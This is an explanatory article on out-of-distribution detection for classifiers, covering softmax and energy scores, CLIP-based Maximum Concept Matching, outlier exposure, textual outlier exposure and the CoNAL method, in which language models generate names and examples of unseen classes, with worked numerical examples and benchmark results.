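# Using AI-generated class names and examples to detect unseen classes without labelled outliers

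## The problem of classes the classifier was never shown

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. Out-of-distribution detection deals with inputs that belong to none of the listed classes. Developers rarely have examples of such inputs for training, because they cannot know in advance what will turn up. One workaround is to have a language model name plausible missing classes, or have a language or image model generate examples of them, and use the results in place of real outliers.

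*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) uses ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: warplane, sports car, brambling, Siamese cat, antelope, Swiss mountain dog, bullfrog, garbage truck, horse and container ship. It pairs them with twenty similar classes for testing, including steam locomotive. If a user gives a classifier with only those ten classes a photograph of a steam locomotive, its ten outputs must still add up to 100%, and none of them stands for "none of these". A locomotive is a big metal thing on wheels, so the classifier may well give "garbage truck" a probability of, say, 95%.

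An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the ten classes and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Steam locomotive is an unseen class because it is not on the list, and the photograph is a semantic outlier, meaning it is OOD because of what it depicts. Ming and colleagues define OOD by the task's class names, regardless of a model's pretraining data, so a locomotive is an outlier here even if that data included thousands of them.

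### Changes of class and changes of style

An input can also differ from the training data while still belonging to one of the listed classes. A pencil sketch of a garbage truck looks nothing like the training photographs, but "garbage truck" is still the right answer. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the set of labels does not. The locomotive is an example of semantic shift, where the labels themselves change. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an input can show either or both.

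For most purposes, a good detector should accept the sketch and reject the locomotive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark of nearly 40 methods on the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K, found that doing both is a significant challenge for every current approach. Yang and colleagues point out that in medical imaging, however, a cautious developer may want to reject anything that departs from the training data, even if only in style. Generated class names and examples mostly address the change of class, so OOD refers to that change from here on.

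Outliers also differ in how closely they resemble the known classes. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels. Far OOD covers classes very different from the known ones, such as buildings for a classifier of bird species. Near OOD covers similar classes, such as zebras when horses are a known class. In fine-grained OOD, the known and unseen classes share one parent category, as when frigatebirds are known and ovenbirds are not.

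The terms "near" and "far" are not used consistently for outliers. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near outliers differ from the known data only in class, while far outliers also differ obviously in style. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, gives typical examples for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as near and handwritten digits or house numbers as far. A detector could reject a handwritten digit just because it is a white stroke on black, so a high score on such far outliers is weak evidence that the detector responds to class at all.

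### Scores, thresholds and how to grade them

Nearly every detector computes a score for the input, where a higher score means more normal, and accepts the input if the score reaches a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of inputs from known classes pass, which requires only ID data.

We can evaluate a score with two measures, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted as normal when the threshold is set to keep 95% of ID inputs. These outliers are called false positives because known inputs count as "positive". AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*). Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

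Both are easy to check with an invented example. Twenty known images score 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.40. Five outliers score as follows.

| Outlier | Score | Passes at 0.60? | Known images that score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam locomotive | 0.89 | yes | 10 |
| Zebra | 0.72 | yes | 16 |
| Moped | 0.50 | no | 19 |
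| Balloon | 0.30 | no | 20 |
| Starfish | 0.20 | no | 20 |

A threshold of 0.60 keeps nineteen of the twenty known images, or 95%. Two of the five outliers also pass, so FPR95 is 40%. There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of a known image and an outlier, and the known image scores higher in 10 + 16 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 85 of them, so AUROC is 85%. If the known image at 0.60 scored 0.45 instead, the threshold would have to drop to 0.45 to keep 95% of the known images. The moped would then pass, raising FPR95 to 60%, while AUROC would fall only to 84%. FPR95 depends on the few hardest known inputs, so two methods can score similarly on one measure and very differently on the other.

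Neither number reflects how common outliers are. If one image in a thousand is an outlier, a detector at the 95% threshold rejects about fifty images from known classes for every outlier it receives.

### Why unseen classes get high confidence

The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. A network with $K$ classes first computes $K$ raw numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the score is the largest:

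$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_{y} \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

Part of the overconfidence comes from the softmax formula. The exponential grows so fast that a small lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%.

Training also contributes because it favours whatever features separate the listed classes from one another. Wheels and steel panels are enough to distinguish garbage trucks from cats and frogs, but a locomotive has both too. The boundaries between classes also extend into regions without training data. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) gives the example of a radiology image that a CIFAR-10 model could label a truck with 100% confidence if the image is well away from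 a boundary, no matter how far it is from the training set. Yang and colleagues add a more mechanical cause. Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages from the training data, and these averages don't fit foreign inputs, which can make the signals abnormally high.

The score is still useful. In the same experiment, real digits got even higher probabilities than noise in 90% of pairs. For CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, the AUROC was 95%. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) kept trucks out of CIFAR-10, then showed them to the classifier, and found that overconfidence in a wrong class was rare among the samples, though it did occur. Text can be harder. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 newsgroup subjects, tested it on five others, and got an AUROC of 75%. *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning* (Xu, Ren and Jia, 2022) attributes the general difficulty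 to surface resemblance, since a news story on an unlisted topic still reads like a news story.

The energy score repairs one defect of softmax. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the logits drops out. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keep it:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

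$T$ is a temperature, most simply set to 1. Low energy indicates a normal input, so the detector uses $-E(x)$ as its score. Suppose one image gives "garbage truck" a logit of 10 and each of the nine other classes a logit of 5, while a second image gives them 5 and 0. Both images have a maximum softmax probability of 0.94, but their negative energies are 10.06 and 5.06. This difference is informative because ordinary training lowers the energy of the training data.

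In a real pair of this kind from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number get softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Switching from softmax scores to energy cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 over six outlier sets from 51.04% to 33.01%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets. Energy is therefore a better default for an ordinary classifier, but it still accepts about a third of the outliers.

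### Detection from the known names alone

Both scores come from a classifier trained on a particular list of classes. With CLIP, a model from OpenAI, the user can change the list without retraining. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors in the same space. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with their accompanying texts, so that an image's vector is close to that of its own description. To classify a photograph, a user writes a sentence such as "this is a photo of a horse" for every class. CLIP then compares the image vector with each sentence vector using cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and assigns the class whose sentence is closest.

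Left at that, CLIP has the ten-output problem again, since some sentence is always closest. Ming and colleagues turned the similarities $s_1(x), \dots, s_K(x)$ into a detector that they call Maximum Concept Matching, or MCM:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_{i} \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 1 in most of their experiments. The formula is again softmax, but it serves a different purpose when applied to similarities. An outlier tends to be about equally similar to all the known names, whereas a known image has one name that stands out. For example, two images might each have a best similarity of 0.26 among 100 class names. If the other 99 similarities are 0.16, MCM gives 0.0110; if they are 0.23, it gives 0.0103. MCM can therefore separate two images that the best similarity alone cannot, and the small difference is enough because only the order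 of the scores matters.

On ImageNet-1K, the softmax step lowered FPR95 from 69.08% to 42.74%. Ming and colleagues also prove that it helps if an outlier's similarities are close to uniform and the temperature is high enough. It did not help in all their tests, though. With pet breeds as the known classes, the highest similarity without softmax did better (0.14% against 1.70%). Cao and colleagues found the same on fine-grained tests, where the averages were 64.11% without softmax and 68.72% with it. This is probably because every bird name matches every bird photograph fairly well, so even a known bird's best match scores only slightly above the others.

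Cao and colleagues' runs of MCM show how much the result depends on the task.

| Known classes | Outliers | Grade | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | Four sets: species, scenes, places, textures | far | 7.10% | 98.66% |
| The ten everyday classes | The twenty similar classes | near | 5.00% | 98.71% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | The same four sets | far | 42.77% | 90.77% |
| 100 bird species | 100 other bird species | fine-grained | 83.58% | 67.51% |

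The fine-grained result is poor, with more than four in five unfamiliar birds going undetected. But the near test with ten classes is easier than either far test, so difficulty doesn't depend only on how closely the outliers resemble the known classes. The number of known classes also has a large effect. On the same four outlier sets, Ming and colleagues report an FPR95 of 0.33% with ten ImageNet classes, 32.58% with a hundred and 42.74% with a thousand. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) describes a similar decline for ordinary classifiers between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and suggests the larger number of classes and the higher error rate as causes.

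MCM remains a common starting point. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it as the default score for medical images, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to settings where the class list changes between environments. MCM's weakness is that its formula compares the locomotive only with names from the known list, none of which describes it well.

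### What a system may use, and what it can generate

A method that works "without labelled outliers" may use the names of the known classes, ID data and pretrained models, but not examples or names of the outliers in the test. MCM uses less than these rules allow because it needs no training images, although setting its threshold to keep 95% of known inputs still requires some of those inputs.

A language model may generate the name of an actual test class, which Xu and colleagues consider legitimate and, in practice, desirable. They nevertheless delete the true name from the generated list in their experiments, in case the language model was trained on the test dataset, and they note that this probably understates how well their method works. The rule thus applies to what the developer supplies, not to what CLIP or the language model learned in training. The approach relies on both models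 having already learned about classes such as locomotives.

Such a system may generate a name ("steam locomotive"), an example (a picture of one, or a sentence on an unlisted topic) or a feature vector, which is the list of numbers a network computes from an input before producing its answer. A generator can produce those numbers directly, without making a picture first.

The output then has two possible uses. With CLIP, a generated name can join the list as an extra class at test time, so that the locomotive has something better to match than "garbage truck"; Cao and colleagues do this, and nobody has to retrain anything. An ordinary classifier with ten outputs has no place for an eleventh name. There the developer needs examples or feature vectors as extra training data, on which the classifier learns to be unconfident, much as in outlier exposure, which uses real data from elsewhere. Xu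 and colleagues take this route and generate names first, then texts to go with them. (Modelling the normal data with a generative model is a separate approach that needs no stand-ins for the outliers.)

A wrong class name is easier to correct when it is used only at test time than when it is used to generate training examples. Suppose the language model proposes "lorry" as a missing class, even though garbage trucks are a known class. At test time, some garbage trucks will match "lorry" best, and the detector may reject them as unseen until someone removes the word. If the developer has instead trained on a thousand generated pictures of lorries, the classifier will have become less confident about garbage trucks, and undoing that requires retraining without the pictures.

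## Outlier exposure: training on real data from elsewhere

The most direct way to make a classifier less sure about a steam locomotive is to train it on pictures of things outside its list of classes and penalise confident answers on them. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) did this with real images and texts that other people had collected for other purposes. These auxiliary outliers need no labels and need not include the classes that later turn up. The hope is that a network trained to be unsure about a wide variety of outliers will also be unsure about outliers it has not seen.

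### The loss

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy on ID data, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Outlier exposure adds a second term for the auxiliary outliers. If $p_i(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $i$ and there are $K$ classes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(x')\Big]$$

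The second term is the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and the uniform distribution, in which every class has probability $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts.

Take a classifier with four classes that gives an auxiliary picture the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The uniform term is

$$-\tfrac{1}{4}(\ln 0.7 + 3\ln 0.1) \approx 1.82 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The lowest possible value is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, reached only when all four probabilities are 0.25, so training still pushes the probabilities closer together. The slope of the term with respect to each logit is $p_i - 1/K$, which is 0.45 for the leading class and −0.15 for each of the others, so a training step lowers the leading class's logit and raises the other three. For a more confident prediction of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the term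 would be 3.46 nats.

Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values using artificial outliers, such as noise and known images cut into shuffled squares, so that the test outliers stayed unknown. In most experiments they trained a finished classifier further, for ten passes over the known images or two over the known texts. Training with both terms from the start worked better but took longer. For CIFAR-10 it reduced the classification error from 5.27% to 4.26%.

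A developer could instead give the network an extra output for "none of these". Hendrycks and colleagues tried this and found that it worked less well than flattening the existing outputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that an extra class works only when the training outliers resemble those in the test. Flattening also doesn't change the list of outputs, which is convenient for a classifier already in use. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, the researchers had to restart from general ImageNet weights to add a sixth output, because a new class disrupts the features a fine-tuned model has learned. For outlier exposure, they could continue from the existing classifier.

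### What the original experiments found

For the small images of CIFAR and SVHN (house numbers), the auxiliary data was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web. For larger images, it was ImageNet-22K (about 22,000 classes) without the thousand classes in ImageNet-1K. For text classifiers, it was sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives the average AUROC over all outlier sets, using the maximum softmax probability as the score.

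| Known data | Auxiliary outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Wikipedia sentences | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC (types of question) | Wikipedia sentences | 82.1% | 99.3% |

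Hendrycks and colleagues also report an FPR95, but they swap the roles of known inputs and outliers in the definition given earlier. Their FPR95 is the share of known inputs wrongly flagged as outliers when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. For CIFAR-10, outlier exposure reduced it from 34.9% to 9.5%.

These averages somewhat overstate the method's performance. Three of the eight outlier sets for CIFAR-100 are artificial noise or blobs, and the average AUROC after exposure on the five sets of real images is about 83.5%. The text outliers come from different sources, such as film reviews, restaurant reviews and emails, which makes the task easier than telling one newsgroup subject from another, where the softmax baseline had performed poorly.

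Still, the training outliers didn't have to look like the test outliers. The house-number classifier was trained with only natural photographs as outliers, and its AUROC for detecting icons and emojis rose from 96.4% to 99.8%.

Synthetic outliers did much worse than real ones in 2018. A network trained on known images with added noise learned to recognise the noise, and it detected new outliers no better than before. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a generative adversarial network, an image generator trained alongside the classifier to produce pictures near its class boundaries. It raised the average AUROC for CIFAR-10 from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training on real outliers raised it to 97.2%. The comparison may understate what the generator could do, because they ran it at its default settings, whereas its inventors had tuned it separately for each outlier set. Image generators have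 also improved greatly since then.

### Why the choice of outliers matters

The places experiment shows most clearly where the method fails. Its auxiliary pictures, from ImageNet-22K, mainly show objects, while the known classes are scenes. After exposure, the AUROC against ImageNet-1K photographs rose from 63.0% to 86.5%. Against 69 kinds of scene missing from the classifier's list, it rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%, and the false alarm rate didn't improve (87.3% before, 87.5% after). The network had probably learned to tell objects from places, which is enough to reduce the second term of the loss but does little to help it detect an unfamiliar kind of place.

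The same pattern appears when CIFAR-100 is the known set. Exposure raised the AUROC only from 75.4% to 75.7% when the outliers were the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but by 11 to 16 points when they were textures, scenes or house numbers. With CIFAR-10 known and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, exposure raised the AUROC from 87.9% to 93.3%. However, Hendrycks and colleagues had removed from the auxiliary set only the images that appear in the CIFAR datasets. Other pictures of CIFAR-100's classes could remain, so part of this gain may come from training on the same classes that served as outliers in the test.

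Distant outliers help little with near ones because the loss rewards any cue that separates the two training sets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* illustrates the underlying problem with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and a detector based on distance in feature space got an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Adding foxes as outliers might force the network to tell cats from dogs, whereas adding photographs of buildings wouldn't.

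The variety of the outliers matters as well as their closeness. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured AUPR, which combines the share of outliers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty, and adding more classes after that barely helped. A CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to only the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly improved. The number of images matters less, since 50,000 pictures from the 80 million did nearly as well as the larger sample.

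Ideally, then, the outliers are both varied and close to the known classes. For text, Hendrycks and colleagues detected outliers significantly better after processing the auxiliary sentences to look more like the known data, which removed easy cues. Giving extra weight to difficult outliers improved results on the hardest test sets but slightly worsened the detection of plain noise. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compared house numbers, CIFAR-10 and generated near outliers as exposure sets for CIFAR-100, and interpreted the results as support for using near outliers.

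Another approach, MixOE, blends the pixels of a known image with those of an outlier and trains the network to give low-confidence predictions for the blend. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this as covering the space between the two sets. MixOE hasn't reliably improved on plain outlier exposure. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, its near-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 80.95%, against 88.30% for the plain method.

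### Results on larger benchmarks

OpenOOD v1.5 is a stricter test than the original experiments because no class appears in both the training outliers and the test outliers. The first version of OpenOOD allowed such overlaps, which OpenOOD v1.5 says turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. For the CIFAR benchmarks, the training outliers came from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, after removing 203 related to CIFAR's classes. For ImageNet-200, which uses 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes, the other 800 served as training outliers. The table compares the softmax score of an ordinary classifier with that of one trained by outlier exposure.

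| Known classes | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% → 94.82% | 90.73% → 96.00% | 95.06% → 94.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% → 88.30% | 77.76% → 81.41% | 77.25% → 76.84% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% → 84.84% | 90.13% → 89.02% | 86.37% → 85.82% |

The gains were large on CIFAR but almost disappeared on ImageNet-200, where detection of far outliers got worse. ASH, which changes only how an ordinary classifier computes its score, reached 93.90% on the same far outliers without training on any outliers.

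Even the 8-point gain on near outliers for CIFAR-100 is less general than it looks. It is an average over two test sets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the training outliers come from the same parent collection as Tiny ImageNet. OpenOOD v1.5 attributes the high score to this similarity. If the score on CIFAR-10 barely changed here, as in the original experiments, the score on Tiny ImageNet must have risen by about 16 points.

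OpenOOD v1.5 has no result for outlier exposure on the full ImageNet-1K. The paper reports that it was hard to collect training outliers that didn't overlap with the test outliers, and that no method of this kind was known to have succeeded at that scale.

Training on outliers can also make a classifier less accurate on known classes shown in an unfamiliar style, which these benchmarks don't measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* used the same 597 classes as outliers for CIFAR-10. Detection improved on most outlier sets, though not on handwritten digits, but accuracy on known classes in an unfamiliar style fell by more than 10%. The paper also reports a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary known images. OpenOOD v1.5 found a drop of less than half a point with the same type of network and the same outliers, so that finding looks weaker. The loss on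 unfamiliar styles is more plausible, because a pencil sketch of a garbage truck may well look more like the auxiliary pictures, which the network has learned to be unsure about, than like the training photographs of garbage trucks.

### Words in place of outlier images

*On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection* (Park, Mok and colleagues, 2023) keeps the loss but replaces the outlier images with text. This is possible because CLIP maps images and text into a shared space, whereas an ordinary image classifier can't take a sentence as input. The method leaves CLIP's two networks unchanged and trains a single linear layer on top, which computes a logit for each known class from an image or text vector. In training, the cross-entropy term uses the vectors of images from known classes, and the uniform term uses the vectors of outlier texts. At test time, the layer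 receives only image vectors, and the detector uses the energy score.

This works to the extent that CLIP's vector for the sentence "a photo of a steam locomotive" is close to its vectors for photographs of steam locomotives. If the layer gives flat predictions around the sentence, it should do the same around the photographs. The match isn't exact, because CLIP's text and image vectors occupy somewhat different regions of the space. Park and colleagues therefore add random noise to the text vectors to spread each sentence over a larger area.

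Their first experiment compares the images in four auxiliary datasets with their class names alone. The known classes are the twenty from the locomotive example, and the outliers are the ten everyday classes. Without auxiliary outliers, FPR95 was 21.49%.

| Auxiliary dataset | FPR95 with its images | FPR95 with its class names |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 29.80% | 19.60% |
| Places | 13.60% | 15.40% |
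| SUN (scenes) | 18.60% | 15.00% |
| iNaturalist (species) | 36.20% | 13.40% |

Two of the four image sets made detection worse than using no outliers, and a developer without test outliers couldn't have known which two. The class names helped in all four cases, even though there were only 47 to 110 names per dataset, compared with thousands of images. Park and colleagues attribute this to the text vectors being closer to the known data than the image vectors were.

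They then generated outlier texts from the known data alone, in three forms:

- **Words.** A text decoder turns each known image into related words, such as "feline" or "mammal" for a Siamese cat. The method keeps words that rank moderately high in similarity to the image and removes the known class names.
- **Descriptions.** GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, describes what each known class looks like, and the method leaves out the class name.
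- **Captions.** BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures, writes captions for known images, and a filter removes those that match the known classes too closely.

Using a description of a Siamese cat as an outlier is odd when Siamese cats are a known class. Park and colleagues defend this by noting that CLIP, given only "light-colored fur with dark points on the face, ears, legs, and tail", retrieves pictures that look noticeably different from Siamese cats. The description is therefore an outlier for CLIP, even though a person would recognise the cat. This defence depends on a weakness in CLIP, and the same sentences might become false outliers with a model that understood descriptions better.

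### The gain of 38.6 points

Park and colleagues report that descriptions reached 99.02% AUROC when ten everyday classes were known and twenty semantically similar ones were outliers. VOS, a competitive visual baseline, reached 60.42%. It models the feature vectors of each known class as a bell-shaped cloud and draws synthetic outliers from the thin edges, so it uses no real outlier images. Exposure to real images did worse than VOS, at 54.51%.

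Most of the 38.6 points probably come from CLIP rather than from text. The visual baselines in the paper's ImageNet-1K comparison run on ordinary image networks, and those in this test probably do too. In another experiment, Park and colleagues ran VOS on CLIP's image vectors with the same known classes and outliers, and it reached 97.77%. Descriptions beat that by about 1.3 points. MCM, which uses CLIP with no training and no outliers, got 98.71% on this pair of class lists in Cao and colleagues' tests.

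Text also has advantages, though they are smaller. VOS took almost four hours to reach 97.77% with images, while a version using class names, synonyms and descriptions reached 97.85% in 18 minutes. With the twenty classes known and the ten as outliers, descriptions lowered FPR95 to 7.20%, from 21.49% for a CLIP-based classifier without outliers. The benefit is modest for bird species, where descriptions reached an AUROC of only 72.33%.

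Results on ImageNet-1K are similar. Park and colleagues quote an FPR95 of 73.80% for exposure to real images and report 58.21% for their captions. Their own classifier without outliers had an FPR95 of 93.87% and an AUROC of 51.72%, close to guessing, so the captions improved it. But MCM had an FPR95 of 42.74% on the same four outlier sets. Someone who already has CLIP would get better results by comparing images with the class names directly than by training this classifier.

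### When real outliers are worth collecting

Real outliers have no generation errors. A photograph of a bridge shows a bridge, while a generator asked for a bridge may produce something else, or text that belongs to a known class. Such errors matter because the loss pushes the model's prediction on every auxiliary example all the way to uniform, whether or not the example is an outlier. Xu and colleagues found that this loss can do harm when the generated text is noisy. Once real data is available, training on it also takes little compute, since 50,000 images and a few extra passes are enough for CIFAR.

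*AP-OOD* (2026) notes that it is hard to find training outliers that fully represent those met in use, for example when detecting machine faults from sound. A factory can record plenty of normal operation but may have only a small set of auxiliary sounds to use as outliers. For text, a large web collection is easy to download but may contain few examples close to the known classes.

Developers also have to remove the known classes from the auxiliary data. A web collection will contain garbage trucks, and each one left in is a false outlier, like the generated pictures of lorries. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich provide a cleaned set of 300,000 images in their code repository, *outlier exposure*. They removed images that belonged to CIFAR's classes or to two scene datasets, and images with divisive metadata. Test sets need the same cleaning, since some contain pictures of known classes.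 With ten everyday classes, a developer can do much of this by searching labels, but with a thousand classes and unlabelled images it is a large job.

*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes methods that clean unlabelled data automatically by clustering the images and picking out those that seem to belong to known classes. One of these methods, UDG, did poorly in OpenOOD v1.5. On ImageNet-200 its near AUROC was 74.30%, nine points lower than with the ordinary softmax score, and its classification accuracy was 68.11%, compared with 86.37% for ordinary training.

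## CoNAL: a language model names new classes and writes examples of them

Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning (CoNAL) uses language models to write outliers for a text classifier, so they don't have to be collected. Xu and colleagues published the method at the ACL conference in 2023. They require the generated text to resemble the training data on the surface, which rules out Wikipedia sentences. The text must also belong to a class that isn't on the classifier's list, which rules out lightly edited training examples.

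### From a few labels to 100,000 examples

AGNews is a collection of short news texts on four topics: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. In one test, Business is the unseen class, so the classifier learns only the other three.

In the first step, GPT-3 generates names for new classes. It receives the instruction "Generate a diverse list of news genres:" followed by the three known labels as an unfinished list, which it continues. A single continuation tends to stay within one narrow group of classes, so Xu and colleagues generate five and pool the names. This step takes little manual work beyond writing the instruction and spelling out abbreviated labels, such as changing LOC to Location.

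Xu and colleagues then remove any generated name that an online thesaurus lists as a synonym of a known label. For example, they remove "happiness" if "joy" is a known class. They also remove the true name of the unseen class. For the Business test, the remaining names include food and drink, weather, and relationships.

GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, then writes the examples. To show the style, its prompt contains one random training example from each known class, with its label. The prompt ends with one of the new names, and GPT-J writes a text to match. In the Business test, the prompt contains a World story, a Sports story and a Sci/Tech story, followed by a name such as "weather". One of the texts for "weather" reports a snowstorm in the American Northeast. Xu and colleagues call the two generation steps Novelty Prompting, and repeat the second until they have 100,000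 examples.

Finally, CoNAL trains BERT-base, a small language model often used for classification, on the real training data and the generated examples together. The score at test time is the ordinary maximum softmax probability, and neither generator is needed.

### A loss that compares confidences

Outlier exposure would push the classifier's prediction on every generated text to uniform. Xu and colleagues expected some of those texts to belong to known classes, so they replaced the uniform term with a milder one. Let $c(x)$ be the largest softmax probability for input $x$, and $D_{\text{gen}}$ the generated set. The contrastive confidence loss is

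$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}},\; x'\sim D_{\text{gen}}}\big[\max\big(0,\; c(x') - c(x)\big)\big]$$

with $\lambda = 1$. Each training step takes 40 known and 40 generated examples and averages the second term over all 1,600 pairs.

If the known example in a pair has a confidence of 0.90, a generated example at 0.70 adds no penalty, and one at 0.95 adds a penalty of 0.05. The generated example at 0.70 would add a penalty of 0.10 if it were paired with a known example at 0.60. Outlier exposure would penalise the confidence of 0.70 regardless of the known example's confidence.

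The difference matters most for false outliers. Suppose GPT-J writes an ordinary sports story for the Business test, where Sports is a known class. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to assign a probability near 1 to the sports stories in the training set but one third to this one. The classifier can do both only by memorising which stories were generated. The contrastive loss allows an easier solution, because its second term is zero whenever the classifier is equally confident about the real and generated stories, even if both confidences are 0.99.

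The slopes of the two losses also differ. With three known classes, the slope of the outlier exposure loss with respect to the leading logit of a generated example is $c - 1/3$, where $c$ is the classifier's confidence. This is 0.66 at a confidence of 0.99. The slope of the contrastive term is at most $c(1-c)$, or about 0.01 at the same confidence. The contrastive term therefore has almost no effect on a confidently recognised sports story, but it also does little about a genuine outlier that the classifier has confidently placed in a known class.

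### Results on fourteen splits

Xu and colleagues made unseen classes by removing some labels from the training data of four existing datasets and keeping them for the test. A split is one choice of which labels to remove.

- TREC-10 sorts questions by the type of answer they ask for (five splits, one class removed in each).
- AGNews sorts news by topic (four splits, one class removed in each).
- Emotion sorts tweets by feeling (four splits, one class removed in each).
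- TACRED sorts sentences by the relation between two marked entities, such as a person and an employer (one split, with the 6 largest classes known and the other 35 unseen).

The table gives the AUROC in percent. The best earlier method on average was kFolden, which trains several classifiers, each with one known class left out, and averages their predictions. The last three rows are oracle comparisons, which use information about the unseen classes that a developer would not have in practice.

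| Method | TREC-10 | AGNews | Emotion | TACRED | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.6 | 76.4 | 85.0 | 46.3 | 71.1 |
| kFolden | 84.7 | 72.5 | 85.3 | 53.1 | 73.9 |
| Examples generated without new names | 88.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 | 49.7 | 77.9 |
| CoNAL | 90.8 | 82.6 | 93.4 | 50.9 | 79.4 |
| True name given | 92.0 | 84.9 | 94.2 | 51.2 | 80.6 |
| True outliers given, contrastive loss | 98.3 | 91.7 | 98.8 | 63.1 | 88.0 |
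| True outliers given, outlier exposure | 99.1 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 89.0 | 96.7 |

CoNAL raised the average across the four datasets from 71.1% to 79.4%. In this average, TACRED's single split counts as much as TREC-10's five splits combined. Without TACRED, the average is 79.3% for ordinary training and 88.9% for CoNAL.

On TACRED, CoNAL did no better than guessing. A classifier with ordinary training did worse than guessing, meaning it was slightly more confident on unseen relations than on known ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies on the types of the two entities. If a person and a job title appear together in only one training class, the classifier may assign every such pair to that class. Generation was also difficult, and roughly 90% of the texts had to be discarded because they didn't contain exactly one subject and one object. Outlier exposure on true outliers reached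 89.0%, so the task is learnable.

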